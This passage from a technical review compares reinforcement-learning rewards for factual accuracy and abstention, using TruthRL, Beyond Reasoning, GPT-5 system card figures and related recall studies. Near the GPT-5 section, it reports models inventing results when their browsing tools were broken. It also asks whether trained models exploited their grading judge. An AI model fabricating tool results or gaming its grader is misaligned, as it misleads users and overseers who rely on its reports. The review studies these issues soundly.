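The models trained with Binary RAR and VeriScore rewards never searched, so those studies cannot show how a better reward combines with added documents. *TruthRL* can show this because Wei and colleagues tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, closed-book and open-book, both before and after training.

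TruthRL trains a model with GRPO, using only questions from CRAG, a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved web pages. During training, a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. The tests use CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In the open-book condition, the model gets up to 50 web pages for each CRAG question, or passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the other three sets. Every prompt includes an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

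An answer key is a better source for grading answers than the raters had in WebGPT or GopherCite. It is also separate from the pages the model reads, so a misleading page cannot cause errors in both the model's answer and the judge's grade.

### Llama on CRAG

The table gives Llama's results as percentages of all CRAG questions. Abstentions are whatever remains after correct and wrong answers.

| | Closed-book | Open-book | Effect of documents |
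|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, untrained | 44.5 | 43.5 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, TruthRL | 16.3 | 19.4 | +3.1 |
| Effect of training | −28.2 | −24.1 | +4.1 |
| Correct, untrained | 40.1 | 48.8 | +8.7 |
| Correct, TruthRL | 38.7 | 56.6 | +17.9 |
| Effect of training | −1.4 | +7.8 | +9.2 |
| "I don't know", untrained | 15.4 | 7.7 | −7.7 |
| "I don't know", TruthRL | 45.0 | 24.0 | −21.0 |
| Effect of training | +29.6 | +16.3 | −13.3 |

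In the grid, the untrained model is "neither" when it answers closed-book and "model only" when it has documents. The trained model is "judge only" or "both". If training and documents acted independently, training would have the same effect in both columns. The interaction measures how far the results depart from that:

$$\text{interaction} = (\text{both} - \text{model only}) - (\text{judge only} - \text{neither}) .$$

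For correct answers it is (56.6 − 48.8) − (38.7 − 40.1), or 9.2 points.

A before-and-after comparison of the model with neither training nor documents and the model with both would show 25.1 points fewer errors and 16.5 points more correct answers. Search contributed almost nothing to the fall in errors, since documents alone removed one point and training alone removed 28.2. The rise in correct answers is harder to divide. Documents alone added 8.7 points and training alone took away 1.4, for a combined gain of 7.3. The other 9.2 points appeared only when the model had both. Someone who measured the effect of adding documents after training would credit them with 17.9 points, more than the whole gain.

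The likely reason is that an answer is hard to find in 50 web pages, and training with this reward taught Llama to find it. Without documents, training mostly changed which questions the model attempted. It attempted 55.0% of them, down from 84.6%. If it had dropped answers at random, correct answers would have fallen to about 26%, but they fell only to 38.7%. On Natural Questions, which supplied none of the training questions, the closed-book gain was almost entirely in selectivity, as errors fell from 49.2% to 30.9% while correct answers went from 43.9% to 43.8%.

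With documents, the trained model made slightly more errors on CRAG, but only because it answered more questions. The share of questions it attempted was 21 percentage points higher with documents than without, and correct answers accounted for 17.9 of those points.

Wei and colleagues do not say, even in their appendices, whether the closed-book and open-book results come from separate training runs. This matters because a model trained only with documents might learn to abstain whenever they are missing. Its closed-book errors would then fall even if it had learned nothing about the limits of its own knowledge. Separate runs seem more likely, though. The trained Llama still attempted more than half of the CRAG questions closed-book and got 70% of those right. The researchers also suggest that imitating reference answers did more harm in the closed-book setting because the model was learning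 to state things it did not know, which would be an odd explanation if the training prompts had included the documents.

### The arm without an answer key

As with WebGPT, the models in the grid's upper row had no training from a judge in this experiment, so the "judge only" effect includes whatever the model would have gained from practice on short questions with any judge. The experiment lacks an arm with the same rewards of +1, 0 and −1 but a judge without an answer key.

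The ICML version adds a baseline called RLHF, which improved truthfulness compared with the untrained models. This baseline might approximate the missing arm, but Wei and colleagues do not describe how they built it. The result would count against the rater-limited hypothesis if the preferences came from people without sources, but it would not be evidence about human raters if they came from the answer key.

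A judge without an answer key might do fairly well. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wei and colleagues took majority votes among several answers from the untrained Llama. As the number of answers grew, errors fell, while correct answers and abstentions increased. Disagreement among the model's answers was already a sign of error, as in Kalai and colleagues' consistency check. A self-scored reward might therefore produce some of the 28 points.

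### Qwen and the errors that both changes remove

The next table gives averages over all four question sets, again as percentages of all questions. The binary reward in its last two rows is a variant that scores "I don't know" as −1, the same as a wrong answer.

| | Llama: wrong | Llama: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, closed-book | 53.1 | 32.1 | 61.4 | 22.7 |
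| Untrained, open-book | 54.1 | 37.7 | 46.5 | 38.6 |
| TruthRL, closed-book | 20.5 | 31.0 | 12.9 | 18.6 |
| TruthRL, open-book | 18.8 | 44.4 | 14.6 | 37.6 |
| Binary reward, closed-book | 63.3 | 36.7 | 70.6 | 28.6 |
| Binary reward, open-book | 47.7 | 52.2 | 50.1 | 47.9 |

Documents alone did not reduce Llama's errors on average. Llama answered more questions correctly with them, but its abstention rate also fell, from 14.8% to 8.2%. Qwen abstained about as often with documents as without, so its errors fell by 14.9 points as its correct answers rose by 15.9.

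Training alone cut Qwen's error rate by 48.5 points. The separate effects of training and retrieval add up to a reduction of 63.4 points, which is impossible because Qwen's initial error rate was only 61.4%. The actual reduction with both was 46.8 points, so the interaction is +16.6 points. Much of this is overlap, because each error can be removed only once. If Qwen gets a question wrong and Wikipedia has the answer, documents can turn the error into a correct answer and training can turn it into "I don't know".

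Comparing proportions allows for this kind of overlap. Documents alone reduced Qwen's error rate to 76% of its original level, and training alone reduced it to 21%. If each had the same proportional effect with or without the other, the error rate with both would be 9.8%. It was 14.6%, so some interaction remains even on this scale. As with Llama, documents made the trained model answer more often. Its attempt rate rose by 20.7 percentage points, with correct answers accounting for 19.0 points and wrong answers for 1.7.

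For both models, training removed most of the errors and documents supplied most of the new correct answers. But greater caution reduced Qwen's correct answers more than Llama's. Closed-book, Qwen lost 4.1 of its 22.7 points of correct answers, while Llama lost 1.1 of 32.1. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Qwen's errors fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, and its correct answers from 7.9% to 3.6%.

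Neither study of web-reading judges had an open-book arm, so we can't compare these interactions with theirs. For a developer whose model will always have search, the relevant comparison is between the open-book rows. Training cut Qwen's open-book errors by 31.9 points and its correct answers by one point. In Llama, it cut open-book errors by 35.3 points and raised correct answers by 6.7 points.

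### The same answer key with a different score

The binary reward tests whether an informed judge is enough to improve factuality. It uses the same answer key and training method as TruthRL, but scores a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. With this reward, Llama's closed-book abstentions fell from 14.8% to zero, while its correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and its errors rose by 10.2 points, from 53.1% to 63.3%.

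With TruthRL, the same model's error rate is 20.5%. The judge had the same information in both runs, so the 43-point difference in error rate comes from how the score treats abstention. This is a problem for the simple rater-limited hypothesis, because the other run made the model state more falsehoods than before even though the judge had the correct answers.

The harm from the binary reward depends partly on what the model can look up. With documents, the binary reward lowered Llama's errors from 54.1% to 47.7%, because correct answers rose by 14.5 points and there were few abstentions to turn into guesses. Qwen's errors rose even with documents, from 46.5% to 50.1%.

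Results with the binary reward also support the explanation that training taught the models to use documents. For correct answers, the interaction (the extra gain from combining training with documents) is 9.9 points in Llama and 3.4 in Qwen with the binary reward, compared with 7.8 and 3.1 with TruthRL. The extra gain is therefore about the same whether or not the reward allows abstention.

Wei and colleagues also tried two intermediate scores. On average, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$. If "I don't know" earns $r$, guessing pays only when

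$$p > \frac{1+r}{2} .$$

The table shows Llama's open-book results on CRAG for four values of $r$, including the binary reward as −1.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence above which guessing pays | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 39.5 | 60.3 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9 | 57.7 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4 | 56.6 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 15.8 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

Errors fall with each step, but the loss of correct answers varies. Going from −1 to −0.5 is a good trade-off, removing 12.6 points of errors and losing 2.6 points of correct answers. Going from 0 to +0.5 removes only 3.6 points of errors and loses 6.1 points of correct answers.

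Wei and colleagues conclude that $r = 0$ is best. This depends partly on their measure of truthfulness, correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the training reward with $r = 0$. If the measure deducted three points for a wrong answer, as in Kalai and colleagues' example with a 75% threshold, the model trained with $r = +0.5$ would score higher than the one trained with $r = 0$, at 3.1 against −1.6.

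The reported reduction in hallucinations also depends on the baseline. The 2025 version of the TruthRL paper reports a reduction of 28.9%, and the ICML version reports up to 40.1%. Both figures are differences in percentage points, and both match the open-book results for Llama, where the average hallucination rate after TruthRL training is 18.8%. The smaller figure is relative to training with the binary reward. The larger is relative to training the model to imitate reference answers, which had increased hallucinations. Compared with the untrained model using the same documents, the reduction is 35.3 points.

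### Other ways to use the key

A model can also learn to abstain by imitating an edited answer key. For a baseline called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was correct, and trained the model on the edited set. Qwen's closed-book errors fell to 11.3%, slightly below TruthRL's 12.9%, but only 9.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 18.6% under TruthRL. Llama did worse than under TruthRL on both counts, with 33.5% wrong and 19.9% correct.

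Imitation seems to have taught the R-Tuning model to be cautious in general as much as to be selective about which questions it answers. It said "I don't know" to 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training. The TruthRL model said it to 2.7% and solved 84.6%, compared with 83.0% for the untrained model. On the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL gave wrong answers 15.5% of the time and abstained on the rest, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time.

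Another variant used the 256 samples to set the reward, giving +1 for "I don't know" on any question where every sample had been wrong. The reward then depended on what the model knew as well as on what was true. With the binary reward, this change cut Llama's average open-book errors from 47.7% to 38.3%. With TruthRL's reward, errors barely changed (18.8% and 18.9%) and correct answers fell slightly. Wei and colleagues suggest that the samples, taken before training, no longer described the model once training had changed it.

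Online training mattered too, as it had for Binary RAR. When the researchers trained Llama with DPO on fixed preference pairs made from the same key's verdicts, its average open-book error rate fell only from 54.1% to 51.1%. Collecting new pairs after each round of training lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% after the fourth.

### When the judge misapplies the key

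A judge that has the correct answer can still grade badly. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based check instead of a language model to compare answers with the key, Llama almost stopped answering. It was wrong on 3.6% of CRAG questions and its score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was −3.6, so almost none of its answers were correct. The researchers think this happened because the rule could not recognise partly correct answers and other subtleties.

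The arithmetic shows how both kinds of bad judging would affect TruthRL's reward. Suppose that the judge accepts a true answer with probability $a$ and a false one with probability $f$, where $a$ is greater than $f$. The expected reward for an answer that has probability $p$ of being right is

$$p(2a-1) + (1-p)(2f-1) ,$$

and it exceeds the 0 for "I don't know" when

$$p > \frac{1-2f}{2(a-f)} .$$

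A perfect judge has $a = 1$ and $f = 0$, which gives a threshold of 50%. If the judge rejects every false answer but also half of the true ones, the threshold rises to 100%, so guessing never raises the expected reward. The rule-based check seems to have had a similar effect. The lenient judge from the earlier example, which accepts every true answer and half of the false ones, lowers the threshold to zero, so any guess raises the expected reward. A rater who cannot check facts is closer to the lenient judge.

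The binary-reward experiments show that the judge's knowledge is not enough by itself. The argument that a suitable score is also not enough by itself depends on this arithmetic, because nobody in the study trained a model with a lenient judge.

### What OpenAI publishes about search

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the ones most people use, and larger models may gain less from this kind of training. In open-book tests on CRAG, TruthRL reduced the error rates of Qwen models by 29.2 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, 21.1 at 7 billion and 8.9 at 32 billion. All three models ended with error rates between 16% and 19%, but the largest started with a much lower rate.

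Some developers report how often their products make errors with search on and off. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, does this for long answers. The questions come from LongFact, which asks about concepts and about particular people, places and other things, and from FActScore's set of biographies. OpenAI's older model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them in groups of ten with a browser. The table shows false claims as a share of all claims, from the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. In the table, "GPT-5" means gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering.

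| | o3, search off | o3, search on | GPT-5, search off | GPT-5, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, particular things | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Comparing one model with search off and on is a good way to measure what search does for the finished product, because the weights are the same. On biographies, search lowers o3's error rate by 18.5 points and GPT-5's by 2.7. These are reductions of 76% and 73%, so almost all of the difference in points comes from o3's much higher starting error rate.

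These figures may slightly overstate the benefit because, with search on, the model and the grader can rely on the same wrong page, as GopherCite and its raters could.

Errors on biographies fell by 85% from o3 to GPT-5 when neither model had documents. Better training may explain the drop, but OpenAI does not disclose enough about that training to treat the comparison as "judge only" against "neither". The card describes the data in general terms, as public, licensed and human-provided material, and says that reinforcement learning taught the models to reason. It does not explain who or what graded factual answers, whether those judges had sources, or how the score treated abstention. The models may also differ in size and in what they learned before any grading. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 that December, describes that model's training data in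 the same general way.

OpenAI says it worked on teaching the models to browse effectively and on reducing hallucinations when they rely on their own knowledge. Both could lower the error rates with search on, and we have no model trained for only one of them.

Part of the improvement may also be due to o3 being unusually inaccurate. With search off, the older GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, got 5.6% of its claims in biographies wrong, much closer to GPT-5's 3.7% than to o3's 24.2%. On LongFact's questions about particular things, GPT-4o's error rate was slightly lower than GPT-5's, at 1.1% against 1.4%. This fits the Meta team's suspicion that reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming can make long answers less accurate, but the suspicion can't be tested here because of the same lack of detail about training.

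GPT-5 improved less over o3 on short questions. On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5 answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. GPT-5 therefore abstained on about 5% of questions and o3 on almost none. GPT-5's error rate was only about an eighth lower than o3's, and its knowledge, as far as these questions measure it, was hardly different. In the biographies, GPT-5 may have avoided errors by leaving out doubtful details, since a model writing a biography can choose what to mention. But SimpleQA is also much harder for both models, which may explain the smaller improvement, and the charts do not show how many claims the biographies contained.

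For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI reports the number of correct claims only with search on. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, while 4.5% and 12.7% of their claims were incorrect. If every claim was either correct or incorrect, GPT-5 made about 0.3 false claims per response and o3 about 1.1. GPT-5 therefore made 0.5 fewer correct claims and 0.8 fewer false claims per response than o3, which is mostly a selectivity gain.

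These figures depend on an automatic grader with web access. OpenAI had people assess some of the same claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. Staff who inspected the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had, which gives some support to the idea that human raters miss false statements. The disagreements are also a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution, since they covered a quarter of the claims that both assessed, while the grader marked only a few per cent of claims as false.

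A model that makes few errors in biographies can still make many in other kinds of claims, such as citations. In a test described in a *Nature* article reposted by Human Progress, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong. GPT-4o had fabricated or muddled about twice as many.

The card describes one relevant reward. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, for example by disabling the browser or making it return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting this. In tests with broken browsing tools, the share of deceptive responses, such as invented results, was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. Judging these responses requires no knowledge of the subject, because the researchers broke the tool and know that the honest response is to report that it failed. The comparison is between two different models, so the 50-point drop cannot all be credited to that reward.

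## Training recall with an answer key: does the reward teach new facts?

Training with an answer key mostly taught TruthRL's models when to abstain. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues instead used a key to get more correct answers from models that never search. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know."

Each question needs a single fact, and the prompt calls for one short answer with no written reasoning, so learning to reason before answering can't explain any gain. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each answer with the reference and accepts paraphrases. Training uses GRPO with five answers per question, eight passes through the questions and a small KL penalty (β = 0.001).

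The team trained on 10,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA. To avoid testing on facts covered in training, they looked up the training questions most similar to each test question and dropped the test question if any of them asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions.

Three other methods used the same answer key. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference answers. DPO trains it on preference pairs to prefer the reference answer over its most frequent wrong answer. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes five answers to each question, trains on a correct one if there is any, and repeats this for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

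| Training | Natural Questions: Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA: Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 | 23.52 | 21.07 | 16.96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.45 | 25.39 | 23.67 | 29.52 | 25.74 | 22.07 |
| Preference pairs | 30.48 | 23.06 | 22.94 | 24.49 | 21.28 | 17.82 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70 | 25.33 | 27.03 | 27.75 | 25.93 | 21.16 |
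| Reinforcement learning | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 | 31.44 | 27.48 | 22.27 |

On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning added between 6 and 11 points. Replacing GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm, gave similar results on Natural Questions.

On Natural Questions, supervised fine-tuning on the answers hardly helped with held-out facts, while reinforcement learning that used the same answers to grade the model's attempts helped a lot. But on PopQA, supervised fine-tuning achieved 76% of the reinforcement-learning gain for Llama, 73% for OLMo and 96% for Qwen. It can't have taught the models the held-out facts. PopQA asks about a small number of relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre, so the models probably learned what kind of answer each relation takes. Reinforcement learning could have taught them the same thing.

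The gains are also modest as a share of the errors. If the models answer every question, as the prompt asks, Llama's error rate on Natural Questions fell from about 70% to 54%. Across the three models and the three sets where training helped, the reward removed between 6% and 24% of the wrong answers. A judge that knew every answer thus left about three quarters or more of the errors in place, which is hard to square with the "mainly" in the rater-limited hypothesis. (The reward also pays for guessing, so a different score might have turned some of those errors into abstentions.)

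### Where the extra correct answers came from

To find out which answers training recovers, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the untrained model and counted the correct ones. They then took the questions the untrained model got wrong when it always picked the most likely next word, and checked how many the trained model got right.

For some Natural Questions items that the untrained model got wrong, 9 to 16 of its 128 sampled answers had been correct. The trained models answered about 52% of these items correctly, whereas drawing another answer from the untrained model would have corrected about 10%. Where none of the 128 samples had been correct, the trained models still answered 6% to 13% of the items correctly, although the judge had never graded an answer to those questions.

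Training did more than make the models give their most common answers more often. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model improved accuracy only slightly, and varying the number of answers between 8 and 64 made no real difference. When the untrained model was wrong, its most common answer was usually wrong too, so training must have made previously less common answers more likely than that one.

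Pass@k measures how often at least one of k samples is correct. On Natural Questions, the trained model found a correct answer in one or two samples about as often as the untrained model did in 16 or 32. When both had the same number of samples, the trained model stayed ahead up to 64, but their scores were nearly equal by 256. Given enough tries, the untrained model could therefore answer most of the questions that the trained model could, though lucky guesses inflate both scores at 256 samples.

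The most surprising result came from varying the training questions. The team grouped them the same way, by how many of 128 sampled answers were correct, and trained a separate model on each group, with equal numbers of questions.

| Correct answers among 128 samples | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

These are averages over the three models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Training on the hardest questions helped more than training on the easiest, although GRPO gives no learning signal when all five answers to a question score the same, as one would expect at both extremes. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to rare correct answers that the reward gradually made more common. The average reward on the hardest questions did start near zero and climb steadily.

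Luck on individual questions cannot account for all of that climb. Eight passes with five answers each give the model only 40 tries at a question. A correct answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 4% chance of appearing at least once in 40 tries, and one with a probability of 0.005 has an 18% chance. Most of these questions would never have produced a rewarded answer if the model had learned each one separately. Learning from the few it answered correctly by luck must have made correct answers to the others more likely, as it did for the test questions.

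A model can have a fact stored in its weights and still give no correct answer in 128 tries. An answer with a probability of 0.005 per try fails to appear in 128 samples 53% of the time. A later correct answer doesn't prove that the fact was stored, since the model may have guessed it. Yang and colleagues accept these limits and treat the count as a measure of how easily the model produces an answer, not whether it has stored the fact.

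*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests storage more directly. The model reads the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and has to complete the passage. If it usually succeeds, the fact counts as encoded, even if the model can't answer an ordinary question about it. For frontier models, obscure facts were only a few points less likely than popular ones to be encoded, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. Running this test on the questions with no correct sample would show how many of the repaired facts the small models had stored.

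### The failure on SimpleQA

No method worked on SimpleQA. With reinforcement learning, Llama fell from 5.43% to 4.74% and Qwen from 4.15% to 3.88%, while OLMo rose from 3.56% to 4.33%. The paper's main explanation is that correct answers were too rare to reward.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the result just described. Training on questions with no success in 128 tries produced most of the full gain, though such questions should yield far less reward than questions with a 4% success rate, which would give about 400 correct answers in the first pass through 2,000 questions. Models trained on the other three sets, where rewards were plentiful, also improved little on SimpleQA. More likely, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters do not store most of these facts, or store them too weakly to produce them, and an appendix to the paper suggests that SimpleQA exceeds their factual capacity.

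Better grading can therefore raise closed-book accuracy, but only for facts the model can already produce at least sometimes. For other facts, the model needs documents or more pretraining. A direct test would add the missing facts to one of two copies of a model, then train both with the same reward. Nobody has done this yet, according to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which reviews the dispute over whether reinforcement learning does more than reorder what a model can already sample.

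### How much of the gain is phrasing

A model can also gain accuracy by learning the format of a dataset's answers. Suppose it outputs "1969" when the reference answer is a full date. It may fail all 128 attempts even though the full date is stored in its weights. If it then happened to output the correct full date during training, the reward would reinforce giving full dates, which would improve its answers to many other questions. This gain would look just like the recovery of stored facts that are very hard to recall.

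Yang and colleagues report some evidence against this. Training on one set of questions raised accuracy on another in nearly every pairing that didn't involve SimpleQA, although the sets differ in subject and style. But the prompt and the judge stayed the same, so any answering habits the model learned that suited this judge would carry over too.

Because the same judge graded both training and test answers, the team compared its grades with people's to see whether the models had learned to exploit it. On 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, the judge never accepted an answer that people rejected. Its agreement with people rose from 89% before training to 95% after, but should have fallen if the models had learned to exploit it.

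However, the judge's only mistakes were rejections of answers that people considered correct. It rejected 11 of 56 such answers before training but only 5 of 64 afterwards, so the number of correct answers rose by 14 according to the judge and by 8 according to people. The sample came from Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where accuracy rose by an average of 11.5 points. Correcting for the judge's rejection rates would reduce that to about 6 points. The correction is very rough because it relies on only 16 rejected answers, and even the rise of 8 in 100 could be chance. Still, a good part of the gain may consist of correct answers that the judge failed to recognise before training.

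Training raised the scores of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters by 12 to 17 points on Natural Questions. After training, the smallest scored 34.12%, almost the same as the untrained 72-billion-parameter model (34.64%). Perhaps the small model already knew nearly as many answers as the large one gave before training. But we would also expect similar gains at every size if the untrained models shared some habit that the judge marked down.

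One experiment counts against phrasing as the whole explanation. The team replaced the judge with a program that required an exact match with the reference, which ought to be the best way to teach a dataset's conventions. This raised accuracy on Natural Questions by only 1.97 points for Llama, 1.36 for OLMo and 3.70 for Qwen, compared with 16.24, 14.12 and 12.70 under the original judge. The team again attributes the smaller gains to rare rewards. Another reason may be that exact matching gives a correct answer with different wording the same zero reward as a false one, so training makes both less likely.

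This is the study's most useful comparison for the rater-limited hypothesis. Both judges had the same answer key and differed only in how well they recognised true answers, and the more accurate judge produced three to ten times the gain. The result supports the idea that accurate judgments matter, with the reservation that the original judge also marked the test.

### Two related studies of recall

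The rule for removing overlapping facts in *Beyond Reasoning* keeps a test question if it shares only its answer with a training question. For example, the rule allows a test question about who wrote the Harry Potter series even if the model has trained on who created Hermione Granger. Rewarding the answer "J.K. Rowling" in training could easily help the model answer the test question.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) largely avoid this in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* by training and testing on different relations. They started with PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in three attempts, and counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in Dolma, a large collection of pretraining text. The 731 training questions, mostly about directors, writers, producers and genres, use pairs that never appeared together. The 208 test questions,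 about composers, parents, capitals and the like, use pairs that appeared together more than 100 times, so the model had probably seen those facts.

Reinforcement learning raised the test score from 0% to 10.1%, or 21 correct answers, compared with two for supervised fine-tuning. The score started at zero only because the researchers picked questions the model had failed, and the untrained model might have got a few right on another attempt. The reward also accepted any response that contained a correct name, so the model could have learned to mention more names.

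The two studies disagree about why reinforcement learning works. Yang and colleagues credit the combination of fresh answers from the current model and penalties for wrong ones, because rejection fine-tuning, which has no penalties, did much worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, rejection fine-tuning reached 9.62%, almost level with reinforcement learning. Zhang's team collected new answers for every batch, while Yang's team did so once per round, which may explain the difference. But Zhang's team used only 208 test questions, so the true gap between the two methods could be several points in either direction.

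Zhang and colleagues think training improves how a model searches the knowledge it has stored. When asked which medical procedure has the code 57.95, a reasoning model went from the chapter to a range of codes and then to the procedure, while an ordinary model answered directly and got it wrong. DeepSeek-V3 trailed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 23.7 points on multiple-choice questions about such codes, but by only 7.5 when the researchers told it to recall the hierarchy first. The prompt contained no medical facts, so DeepSeek-V3 must have stored more of them than its direct answers showed.

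Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason before answering TriviaQA questions. The reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0.5 for an answer that merely contained it. They scored the results in two ways. The first required an exact match. In the second, another model picked out the one answer the response stated most confidently, which counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

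| GPT-OSS-20B | Exact match: before | After | Extracted answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, the gain was 27.1 points by exact match but 9.9 by the more lenient measure, so nearly two thirds of it came from changes in the form of the answers. The remainder suggests a real improvement in recall. This improvement carried over weakly to Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, and the small rise on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

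The reasoning did not look much better. It grew from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and the trained model often just stated the right answer sooner. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that meaningless filler in place of the reasoning text also helps models recall facts, though less than real reasoning does. So we may not learn much about how reasoning helps by reading it.

### The same models with a judge that has no key

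None of these three studies trained a comparison model with a judge that lacked the answer key. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) did, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One version used the answer key, while another had no source of facts and rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its own earlier samples agreed on, or for abstaining when they disagreed.

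On new questions the two versions did about equally well. Rescored with the true answers on a scale from 0 to 100, the untrained models averaged 66.7, those trained with the key 70.1 and those trained on their own votes 69.9. The figure for the key excludes four runs in which the model ended up abstaining on every question. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the accuracy of the key-trained models was within half a point of its level before training. They estimate that a judge's knowledge corrects about one new answer in a hundred.

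Binary RAR also left forced-answer accuracy flat, but in *Beyond Reasoning* the same two models gained between 5 and 16 points on the same three datasets. One difference is that the reward in *Beyond Reasoning* gives no credit for abstaining, which pushes a model to find an answer. That may not be enough to produce the gains by itself, because TruthRL's binary reward also credited only correct answers, and Llama's small closed-book gain under it could have come entirely from guessing where it used to abstain.

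Yue and Vance also trained less, using 750 questions and 120 steps, with a KL penalty of 0.2. The other study used up to 10,000 questions and about 625 steps, with a penalty of 0.001. Yue and Vance's tests also left less room for improvement. Untrained Llama scored 80.7 on their PopQA questions, meaning at least 61% of its answers were right, compared with 23.52% in the other study. They counted an answer as correct if either the key or a second model accepted it, so learning a dataset's phrasing would have raised scores little. Each of these differences could explain part of the disagreement, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

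Yue and Vance also trained models with the kind of lenient judge that the rater-limited hypothesis describes. The judge, a 9-billion-parameter model with no reference answers, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. After this training, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. It made more errors because it had never learned to abstain. It had not picked up the judge's mistakes about particular facts, since only 9% of the tendency to repeat rewarded errors carried over to new questions.

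Making this judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of answers, caused a different problem. The judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training set about capitals of former states, and after training, Llama refused to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known. When "I don't know" was blocked, Llama still named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.
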